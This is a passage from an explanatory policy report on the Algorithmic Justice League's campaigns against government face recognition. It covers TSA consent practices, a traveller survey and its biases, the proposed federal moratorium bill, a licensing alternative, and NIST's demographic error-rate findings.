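The same problem is less severe at TSA, which has always described its face scans as voluntary. At a standard checkpoint, an officer's machine photographs the traveller, makes a faceprint and compares it with one made from the photo on the traveller's identity document. Anyone may opt out and have the officer check the document by eye. TSA has a stronger consent rule for PreCheck Touchless ID, which uses a riskier kind of matching. Travellers must opt in before the system searches for them in a gallery of people due to fly that day.

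AJL began collecting "scorecards" from travellers in the summer of 2023. On 8 March 2024 Buolamwini gave early results, without a sample size, to the US Commission on Civil Rights, a federal body that investigates discrimination but cannot make binding rules. Over 90% of respondents had received no clear notice of the programme, over 85% had seen no clear sign that they could opt out, and over 95% said officers had not asked whether they wanted to take part. About 95% did not want the government to hold their face data.

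She also described her own experience at Boston's Logan airport that February. The sign banning weapons stood at the entrance to the queue, in red and black on white. The face-scan sign was light blue on dark blue and stood near the officers' desks, with barriers hiding part of the text. It used the phrase "biometric identity verification", which many travellers would not connect with face recognition. She knew the rules better than almost anyone there, but with a long queue behind her and a police dog nearby, she still felt pressure to comply, and she calls the result "coerced consent".

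*Comply To Fly?*, the full study, followed in July 2025. Buolamwini and colleagues gathered 864 responses through AJL's website, social media, emails and newsletters. They left out reports about border control and airline boarding gates, then concentrated on 420 responses from 91 airports. These concerned flights from 1 March 2024, when TSA considered the programme fully operational, to 2 June 2025. Respondents answered fixed questions and described in their own words what had happened. AJL's team tagged the descriptions by hand without seeing the traveller's demographic details, airport or date of travel.

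| Finding | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no sign about the right to opt out | 233 of 420 | 55.5% |
| Received no clear information about the programme | 311 of 420 | 74% |
| An officer told them they could opt out | 4 of 420 | 1% |
| Asked to opt out and succeeded | 195 of 237 | 82.3% |
| Asked to opt out but were scanned anyway | 29 of 237 | 12.2% |
| Described negative treatment by officers | 130 of 192 who described their treatment | 67% |

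Of the 187 people who saw a sign, 90 still said they had received no clear information. Twenty-three respondents said officers told them something false, such as that the scan was compulsory or that refusing would put them on a list. Another 27 said officers set them aside for extra manual checks after they opted out, and one of them missed a flight partly because of the delay.

The best evidence for opt-in comes from the 174 people who did not ask to opt out. Under TSA's rule, all of them count as willing. But 83 did not know they could refuse, 48 said the camera had scanned them before they could speak, and 35 were afraid of the consequences. Only 8 answered "no" without giving a reason. The survey had no separate answer for people who were happy to be scanned, though they could have chosen "no".

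### How far the survey can be trusted

People chose whether to take the survey, and many heard of it from AJL. Annoyed travellers had more reason to respond than those who gave the process no thought. Of the 420 responses, 49 came from Boston, where AJL is based. More than half of the respondents had asked to opt out, which is surely far above the rate among all travellers.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let $q$ be the share of respondents who report a problem, and suppose people with that problem are $k$ times as likely to respond as people without it. The true share among travellers is then

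$$p = \frac{q}{q + k(1-q)}$$

For missing signs, $q$ is 0.555, so the true share would be only about 20% if $k$ were 5. For officers not mentioning the right to refuse, $q$ is 0.99, and the true share would still be about 95% with the same $k$. The second finding is therefore much less sensitive to this bias. The bias could also run the other way for signs, since someone who has read AJL's advice is more likely to look for one.

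But the survey's more reliable finding, about officers' silence at the desk, does not show that they broke their rules. TSA relies mainly on signs to inform people, so the silence is mostly by design. Some respondents reported conduct that would break the rules, such as officers ignoring refusals or making false statements. The survey cannot show how common this is, but the reports suggest that it happens at more than one airport, which is enough to justify an investigation. The survey also does not test for discrimination. Respondents in every demographic group described bad treatment, and AJL left comparisons between groups to later work.

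Some coverage overstated the survey's numbers. Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) attributes to Buolamwini the claim that 74% did not know they could opt out. The survey found that 74% received no clear information, while 95 people, about 23%, reported not knowing. Fight for the Future's *Bombshell airport facial recognition report today* (2025) states that 80% of those surveyed were concerned about the collection of face data. That percentage is based on 293 of the 365 people who wrote down a concern, and those 293 make up 70% of all 420 respondents.

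The later results on signs and notice were also better than the early ones, so the March 2024 percentages are out of date. TSA may have responded to criticism, or it may just have finished putting up signs as the pilot became a permanent programme.

### TSA's position and AJL's demands

AJL met TSA and Homeland Security officials to discuss the complaints, but TSA does not appear to have answered the report point by point. Under its published policy, travellers may decline the photo without penalty, a longer wait or the loss of their place in the queue. In a 2020 privacy assessment, the department recognised the risk that passengers would not know TSA was photographing them, but judged it "mitigated" because posing for a camera is obvious and signs would explain the alternative. Passengers who notice the camera may still not know that they can refuse.

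TSA could also point out that travellers filed 97 complaints about face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, while the agency receives about 2,000 reports of all kinds a day. AJL replies that TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition. Neither count measures how often problems occur. Independent inspectors could estimate that by visiting a random selection of checkpoints. In May 2025, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, recommended regular independent assessments of signs and officers' compliance.

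In March 2024 AJL asked TSA for information that would let outsiders check its claims:

- error rates for each airport and month, broken down by race, gender, age and skin colour, with an independent audit
- what data it had collected, including faceprints, how long it kept them and what proved their deletion
- which contractors had access to the data and who had authorised its collection
- how it made sure officers told people of their right to refuse, and what penalty they faced for violating it

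It also wanted clearer signs that used the words "facial recognition", and airport announcements in English and Spanish. These requests would cost little, and TSA could grant most of them without ending the scans.

By July 2025 AJL was asking for much more, calling on TSA to halt face recognition at domestic checkpoints while the public debated it. It wanted any later programme to be opt-in and approved by Congress. It also wanted officers always to check children by eye, and TSA to set up a dedicated complaints procedure by December 2025. The watchdog's staff asked for less, recommending that the scans stay voluntary, that TSA keep live photos no longer than matching requires, and that it handle complaints properly.

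EPIC's *Coalition Letter on Pausing TSA use of FRT* (2024), sent that May, had already urged Congress to freeze the expansion. It cited Buolamwini's testimony and included an AJL photograph of a blocked sign. TSA continued the expansion, taking the scanners from 16 airports in early 2023 to more than 250 by May 2025, with plans for over 430.

### The privacy bills

The bill closest to AJL's airport demands is the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, first introduced in November 2023. That version would have ended TSA's face recognition unless Congress authorised it. A milder version from May 2025 would let the scans continue but strengthen the right to refuse them and limit what TSA may store. In July 2025 Fight for the Future said that a popular bipartisan bill, almost certainly this one, was advancing despite heavy industry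 lobbying. The 2025 version will lapse if it does not become law before the congressional term ends in January 2027.

The National Biometric Information Privacy Act, which Merkley and Bernie Sanders introduced in 2020, would have required companies to get written permission before collecting faceprints and allowed people to sue them. It was aimed at private companies, so it would not have given travellers a right to refuse TSA's face scans. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2021.

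The public record of the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) does not show that it endorsed either bill. AJL lists its IRS and airport campaigns among its advocacy but mentions neither bill, though the list is known to be incomplete. In its report, AJL asks that any biometric programme at airports require approval from Congress, which fits the 2023 version of the travellers' bill better than the 2025 one.

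## Halting government use of face recognition: the case for a moratorium

AJL's third demand is that federal agencies stop using face recognition altogether, even on people who don't refuse it, until Congress passes a law allowing it. To achieve this, AJL has backed the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which Democrats introduced in 2020, 2021 and 2023.

### What the bill would do

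The *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* would forbid any federal agency, official or contractor to acquire, possess, access or use a "biometric surveillance system" in the United States, including at airports and in border zones. The term covers software that recognises faces or voices, or that identifies people from a distance by their gait or other fixed traits. The ban applies to both live video and stored photographs. The bill does not cover fingerprints or palm prints. Agencies also could not use information from a system that someone else runs, so they could not avoid the ban by having a private company do the search.

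To restrict local police use of face recognition, the bill would withhold Byrne grants, which help pay for local law enforcement, from any state or local government that did not comply with a similar ban of its own. The sponsors' summaries refer to federal grants in general, but the bill's text covers only Byrne grants. A city could keep using the software if it was willing to lose the grant.

The federal government could not use as evidence any information obtained in violation of the ban. People harmed by a violation could sue the government for damages, including punitive damages, and state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. Officials who violated the ban could face retraining, suspension or dismissal.

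Only an act of Congress could permit a use again, and it would have to spell out:

- who may use the system, for what purposes and with which kind of biometric data
- how they may keep, share and audit the information
- minimum accuracy, with results by gender, skin colour and age
- protections for due process, privacy, free speech and equal treatment
- how the government will enforce all this

One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later law could authorise face recognition with weaker safeguards than the bill requires. The bill's main effect would be to make agencies get permission before using face recognition, which they can now generally use unless a law forbids it.

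### Why AJL wants a broad definition

A law limited to face matching would not cover Buolamwini's example of searching video by skin tone. A detective could search a day of street footage for every bearded man with dark skin and get a list of people to stop, chosen partly by their colour. The moratorium bill probably covers this, because its definition of facial recognition includes "capturing information about an individual" from the face.

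Buolamwini also wants a definition that companies and agencies cannot avoid by renaming a product. TSA's signs use the term "biometric identity", for example, and a vendor might use "face matching". She recommends regulating "remote biometric technologies" as a group, including software that recognises a person's gait, voice or iris.

A ban this broad could also stop harmless uses. AJL takes its umbrella term from a 2012 Federal Trade Commission workshop, which applied it to any technology that extracts data from images of faces. Read literally, that definition includes software that finds faces in order to blur them. Even the bill's narrower wording might stop a federal employee from unlocking a work phone with her face. A regulator can apply lighter rules to harmless uses, but a ban stops all of them until Congress makes exceptions.

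### Who backed it, and when

Fight for the Future's *Congress introduces legislation that effectively bans law enforcement use of facial recognition* (2020) announced the first version of the bill on 25 June 2020. On 22 July, the office of Senator Edward Markey, the lead sponsor, listed AJL among the new endorsers in *Coalition of endorsing organizations and Congressional co-sponsors grows* (2020).

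In February 2021 Buolamwini signed, in her own name, a letter from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021) and more than 40 other organisations that asked President Biden to impose a moratorium by executive order and support Markey's bill. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill on 15 June 2021, the announcement by Representative Pramila Jayapal's office, *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation* (2021), named Buolamwini as an individual endorser but did not list AJL.

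Neither is among the 24 endorsers of the March 2023 version listed in *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation* (2023), also from Jayapal's office. Their absence does not mean they had changed their minds, since Amnesty International and Public Citizen had also dropped off the list, and Buolamwini was still arguing for non-use a year later.

The bill has made little progress. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Renew Effort to Ban Federal Agencies from Using Facial Recognition Tech* (2021), the 2020 version never left committee. LegiScan's page on the 2023 Senate bill records no action after its referral to the Judiciary Committee. The 2023 bill expired in January 2025, and its sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced it.

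On 5 February 2026, Markey, Jayapal, Merkley and Wyden introduced a narrower bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. According to Jayapal's office in *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), it would bar Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection from using face recognition and other biometric identification, and require the deletion of data already collected for these systems. It would therefore cover Mobile Fortify, the app that immigration agents use in the street, but not TSA's checkpoints or the FBI. The eight groups endorsing the bill include the ACLU, EPIC and Fight for the Future. AJL is not among them, and there is no public sign that it has endorsed the bill separately.

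### A pause, a permanent ban or a licence

The moratorium's supporters have different goals. In the 2021 announcement, Senator Jeff Merkley wanted a halt until the technology was "ready for primetime", while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban for all law enforcement. Fight for the Future favours a permanent ban. It compares the technology to nuclear and biological weapons in *Congress Re-introduces Bill that Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2021) and says "It should be abolished." They could all support the same bill because they disagree mainly about what Congress should do afterwards.

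A moratorium can also be much milder. Biometric Update's *Proposed U.S. Senate bill to halt facial biometrics use by law enforcement* describes a 2020 proposal by Merkley and Senator Cory Booker to pause police use of face recognition until a commission had studied it. Police could still have run searches with a warrant.

Four weeks before the first moratorium bill, Buolamwini and three other computer scientists had proposed a licensing system. Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild*, call for a federal office modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell. A grant to AJL paid for the paper. The system would work roughly as follows:

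1. The manufacturer states the intended use: whom the software analyses, who operates it, under what conditions, and which decisions it may support.
2. The office assigns that use to a risk class. Sorting personal photos is low risk, unlocking a phone is medium, and searching a felony database for a suspect is high.
3. Experts examine the manufacturer's evidence and approve or reject the product for that type of use.
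4. High-risk uses need a further approval for each place that adopts them, much as a doctor must prescribe an approved drug to a particular patient.
5. For medium- and high-risk uses, manufacturers and users must keep records of errors and harms.

For face recognition on police body cameras, the paper suggests approval of the product, then approval by the affected communities in each region, and finally certification of each officer.

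The paper says that temporary bans "buy time" but are not a good long-term solution. AJL endorsed the moratorium eight weeks later, which is consistent with this if the halt comes first and the licensing office then replaces it. But the bill requires Congress to specify the users, purposes and type of biometric data, whereas the paper proposes that experts decide, because general laws cannot anticipate every use. A law that only created the office and let it issue licences would probably not meet the bill's conditions, so Congress would have to change them. Licensing would also allow some police searches, which supporters of a permanent ban reject. AJL promises "guidelines and redlines" on its web page *Facial Recognition Technologies In The Wild*, but the paper leaves open which uses should be off limits.

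The comparison with medicine also has a weakness. A patient usually chooses to take a drug and stands to benefit from it, whereas a person whose face turns up in a police search has made no such choice and may bear the risk without any benefit.

### The argument for stopping now

AJL's testimony and the statements it has supported amount to this argument:

1. Face recognition makes more mistakes on some groups than on others, and the mistakes can cost people their liberty.
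2. Even accurate face recognition lets a government track people and single them out.
3. The present rules prevent neither harm.
4. Agencies should therefore stop using it until effective safeguards are in place.

Buolamwini cites Detroit police's wrongful arrests of Williams, Oliver and Woodruff, who are all Black, as evidence of harmful mistakes. Police arrested Williams outside his home when he got back from work, while his wife and their two small girls watched. The ACLU's letter also cites Nijeer Parks, another Black man whom police wrongly jailed.

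These cases prove that a false match can put an innocent person in a cell, but not how often this happens or how much of the racial pattern comes from the software. Nobody has a full count of searches or mistaken arrests. If police run more searches for Black suspects, or their databases hold more Black faces, an algorithm with equal error rates would still lead to more wrongful arrests of Black people. Those people would still have been wronged, but a better algorithm would not fix the problem. Because local police made these arrests, the moratorium would have reached Detroit only through its Byrne grants.

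### What the federal tests measure

Buolamwini's 2024 testimony supports the claim of unequal errors with the false match rate of 0.0189 for older West African women. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how such rates are calculated. The algorithm compares good-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and the false match rate is the share of pairs it wrongly treats as one person. For these women, that was about one pair in 53. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000, which makes the rate for these women 630 times the overall rate.

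The 3,000-fold ratio compares the worst-served group with the best-served one, younger Eastern European men. Dividing the women's rate of 0.0189 by 3,000 gives 0.0000063, so the men's rate was at most about six false matches per million pairs. If the men's rate had doubled, the ratio would have halved with no change in the women's rate. Buolamwini also gives a steadier comparison: the women's rate was 15 times the average across all groups.

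The consequences depend on how an agency uses the software. At an airport checkpoint, a false match helps an impostor who is carrying the woman's passport, but it does not stop the woman herself. In a database search, it can make her a suspect. At the same threshold, the earlier formula for independent comparisons gives the chance that a woman from this group who is not in the database falsely matches at least one of 100 similar women:

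$$1-(1-0.0189)^{100}\approx 85\%$$

For the men, the figure is about 0.06%. NIST warns that some search algorithms work differently, and an operator can choose a stricter threshold, so real searches need their own tests.

NIST has also run those tests. Its slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, show that one algorithm returned false matches about 19 times as often for West African women as for Eastern European women. For another algorithm, the difference was at most threefold. The 19-fold figure may understate the first algorithm's problem, because the database held 27,994 Eastern European women but only 10,675 West African women. If most false matches occur within the same group, West African women had fewer chances of being falsely matched, and the gap per woman in the database was closer to 50-fold.

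Error rates in one-to-one comparisons also still differ between demographic groups. In *Face Recognition* (2026), presented in June, NIST's Patrick Grother reported that one algorithm falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from Poland, and about one in 1,550 from Ghana.

Unequal error rates are still a problem, but their size varies widely between algorithms. NIST reported in 2019 that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. That finding supports restricting which algorithms agencies may buy at least as strongly as it supports a moratorium. Buolamwini objects that agencies have not fully disclosed which algorithms they use, so the public cannot tell whether those algorithms are accurate and equitable.

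The Security Industry Association, a trade group, objects that large ratios can exaggerate small risks. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, it gives an example in which the false match rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, but still only 0.1%. This is a fair point about a single comparison, but on the same simple model as before, searching 1,000 similar people would give a 63% chance of a false match for a Black woman and about 10% for a white man.

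### Whether a person can catch the mistake

In police investigations, a person often decides whether a face matches. Grother explains that an investigative search can run with no similarity threshold, returning the most similar faces for a person to review. If the culprit is not in the database, every face returned belongs to someone else, and preventing a false match depends on the reviewer rejecting faces that the software chose for their resemblance to the culprit.

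*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026) finds that reviewers' ability to spot false matches varies with the algorithm and its security settings. A rule that only requires human review will therefore protect people better in some systems than in others. False matches are a particular danger with distant security cameras because, as Grother shows, comparing very low-resolution pictures can produce high similarity scores for different people.

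### Tracking, profiling and the present rules

More accurate software does not resolve the worry about surveillance and may increase it. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people, and current algorithms found it from later photographs, including one in full profile. He concludes that a search with a leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database and the pictures are good and recent enough. A government with cameras in the right places could use this ability to record who attended a protest or visited an abortion clinic.

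Buolamwini's testimony includes an example of harm that a more accurate system would not have prevented. A woman with vision loss nearly lost her home in public housing after cameras and face recognition, bought with federal money, suggested that she had lent her entry fob to someone. She had in fact lent it to a friend who was bringing her groceries.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposes a moratorium but accepts part of this argument. It acknowledges in *US Chamber RFI Response Biometric Technologies* (2022) that highly accurate software combined with surveillance cameras could track people in ways that infringe their privacy.

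The claim that present rules prevent neither harm is also largely right. The Blueprint was not binding and exempted much police work, and the Trump administration has replaced the OMB guidance that required agencies to test for disparities. Civil rights law and the Constitution still apply, but people cannot easily challenge a search they do not know about. The National Academies' *Advances in facial recognition technology have outpaced laws, regulations* also concludes that the law has fallen behind. The Academies' report recommends that the White House consider an executive order on guidelines for federal agencies. It also discusses new legislation, but does not treat a general halt as the obvious remedy.

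### Whether stopping is the right answer

Buolamwini insists that stopping is possible and says these technologies "are not a genie that has escaped from the bottle". By February 2021, at least fifteen municipalities, including Boston and San Francisco, had banned government use of face recognition, according to the ACLU's letter. The bans are good evidence that a government can do without the technology, though they do not show what it gives up.

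Industry groups say a moratorium would block valuable uses of face recognition. Security Sales & Integration's *Federal Ban on Facial Recognition Reintroduced; SIA Opposes, Speaks Out* (2021) reports that the Security Industry Association opposes the bill. The Chamber of Commerce argues against "moratoriums or blanket prohibitions" and wants rules that match the risk of each use. Its best example is the case of a man who stalked 30 high-school girls and young women through social media. Federal investigators got a warrant, used face recognition to identify him and arrested him. The Chamber also warns that broad federal limits would undermine the system for checking travellers' departures that Congress ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

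The stalking case is a serious objection to a complete halt, which would have prevented that search unless Congress had already authorised it. But the investigators had a warrant, so the case does not support letting agencies search without one. Merkley and Booker's earlier proposal would have allowed a search with a warrant, as in this case.

The ACLU's letter cites the January 2021 attack on the Capitol to counter the argument that police need face recognition. The ACLU says the technology was "simply unnecessary" because police could identify many rioters from the rioters' own social media posts. Other evidence was enough in those cases, but the claim is too sweeping because some victims' only evidence is a photograph of a stranger.

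Daniel Castro of ITIF objects that people often misunderstand the technology and that biometrics are a simple, effective way to verify identity, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion*. This argument supports checking a traveller against her passport better than it supports searching a crowd. The moratorium would stop both, but the licensing plan Buolamwini co-wrote could treat them differently.

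A moratorium would also last until Congress acts, and Congress has let this bill die three times, so a useful search could stay illegal for years. Supporters can fairly reply that congressional inaction now favours the agencies, which keep expanding their use of face recognition. The case for a halt is strongest for street scans and mass tracking, where people have no real chance to refuse and an error can lead to detention. It is much weaker for a voluntary identity check with a good alternative.

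### What proof could end the halt

Buolamwini wants "affirmative proof" before agencies use face recognition, but she also says "even flawless facial recognition" would be dangerous. An agency might take the request for proof to mean that a fair system is acceptable, and then find that perfect test results are not enough.

The two positions are compatible if fairness is necessary but not sufficient for government use of face recognition. Her wording supports this reading, since she requires proof about rights as well as discrimination and ranks people's ability to choose above accuracy. On this reading, a consensual identity check might be allowed, but secret tracking of protesters never would be. She does not specify in her testimony which police uses, if any, could be allowed. This omission lets AJL work with groups that want a permanent ban, but it leaves agencies unsure what they would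 have to prove.

Even the fairness half is demanding. To show with 95% confidence that a group's false match rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 independent comparisons with no false matches, and must repeat this for every other group. A large laboratory can do that with good portraits. The result would be much weaker evidence of how the system performs on a dim street, and Learned-Miller and colleagues warn that good performance on a benchmark "is not a green light". They want evidence that high-risk systems work in the actual conditions of use.

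The moratorium would make that evidence hard to collect. It lets NIST keep testing commercial systems but does not exempt other agencies. An agency that wanted to show its system was fair in the field would first need Congress to authorise the trial.
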